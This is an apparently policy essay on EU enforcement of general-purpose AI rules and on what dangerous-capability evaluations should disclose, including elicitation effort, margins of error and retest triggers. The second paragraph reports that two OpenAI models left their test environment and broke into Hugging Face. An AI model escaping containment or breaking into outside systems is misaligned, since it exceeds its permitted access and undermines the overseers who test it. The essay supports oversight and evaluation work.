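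Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

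Regulators still depend heavily on what companies tell them. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Gao also reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission can already act against a model's developer, but the most detailed duties for people who build systems from the model are at least a year away.

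### What an assessment should state

Useful assessments state which systems the evaluators tested and how far they think the results extend. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example. It covers two dangers, automated AI research and uncontrolled replication, and gives a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also cites METR's earlier judgement that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create these risks, so the conclusion extends beyond one set of weights. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

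For a pretrained model, the main statements might look like this (the details are invented):

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The published weights, and a copy that the evaluators trained to follow instructions and use a shell |
| Loops and tools | A loop that presents the task as a shell log, the same loop with best-of-16, a web browser, and teams of ten agents with a shared file |
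| Effort | Five people for six weeks, €200,000 of further training, and 300 attempts at each dangerous task |
| Margin | Success could become ten times as likely within two years through better loops and training |
| Reasons to retest | A new training method, a much better loop, a serious incident, or a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt |

Even a long run of failed attempts can leave a risk that the developer would have to justify by other means. If a system fails all of twenty attempts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 14%. After 300 failures with no successes, that limit falls to 1%. But if better methods then make success ten times as likely, the rate could reach 10%. At that rate, someone with a reliable checker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

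Effort also includes how hard the evaluators tried to find better methods. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that evaluations need to uncover the full range of what people can use a model to achieve. Readers could judge the margin better if evaluators reported how much each improvement in the prompt, loop or training added to the score. If the last week of work still doubled the success rate, an outsider with another month could probably raise it further.

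Under the Code, developers have to update their reports when further post-training, extra tools or more computing power materially change what a model can do. Better evaluation methods can also require an update. METR (2025) includes similar triggers in an example safety framework, with lighter tests at some points and full tests at others. A trigger should be specific enough for someone to notice when it is met, such as "a public loop solves twice as many of our test tasks" rather than "capabilities improve".

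If a hosted model fails a retest, its developer can restrict or withdraw it. If an open model fails, the developer can warn people who need to defend themselves and use the result to inform the next release, but can't recall the copies. The original margin therefore has to cover improvements for as long as the weights are likely to be worth using.
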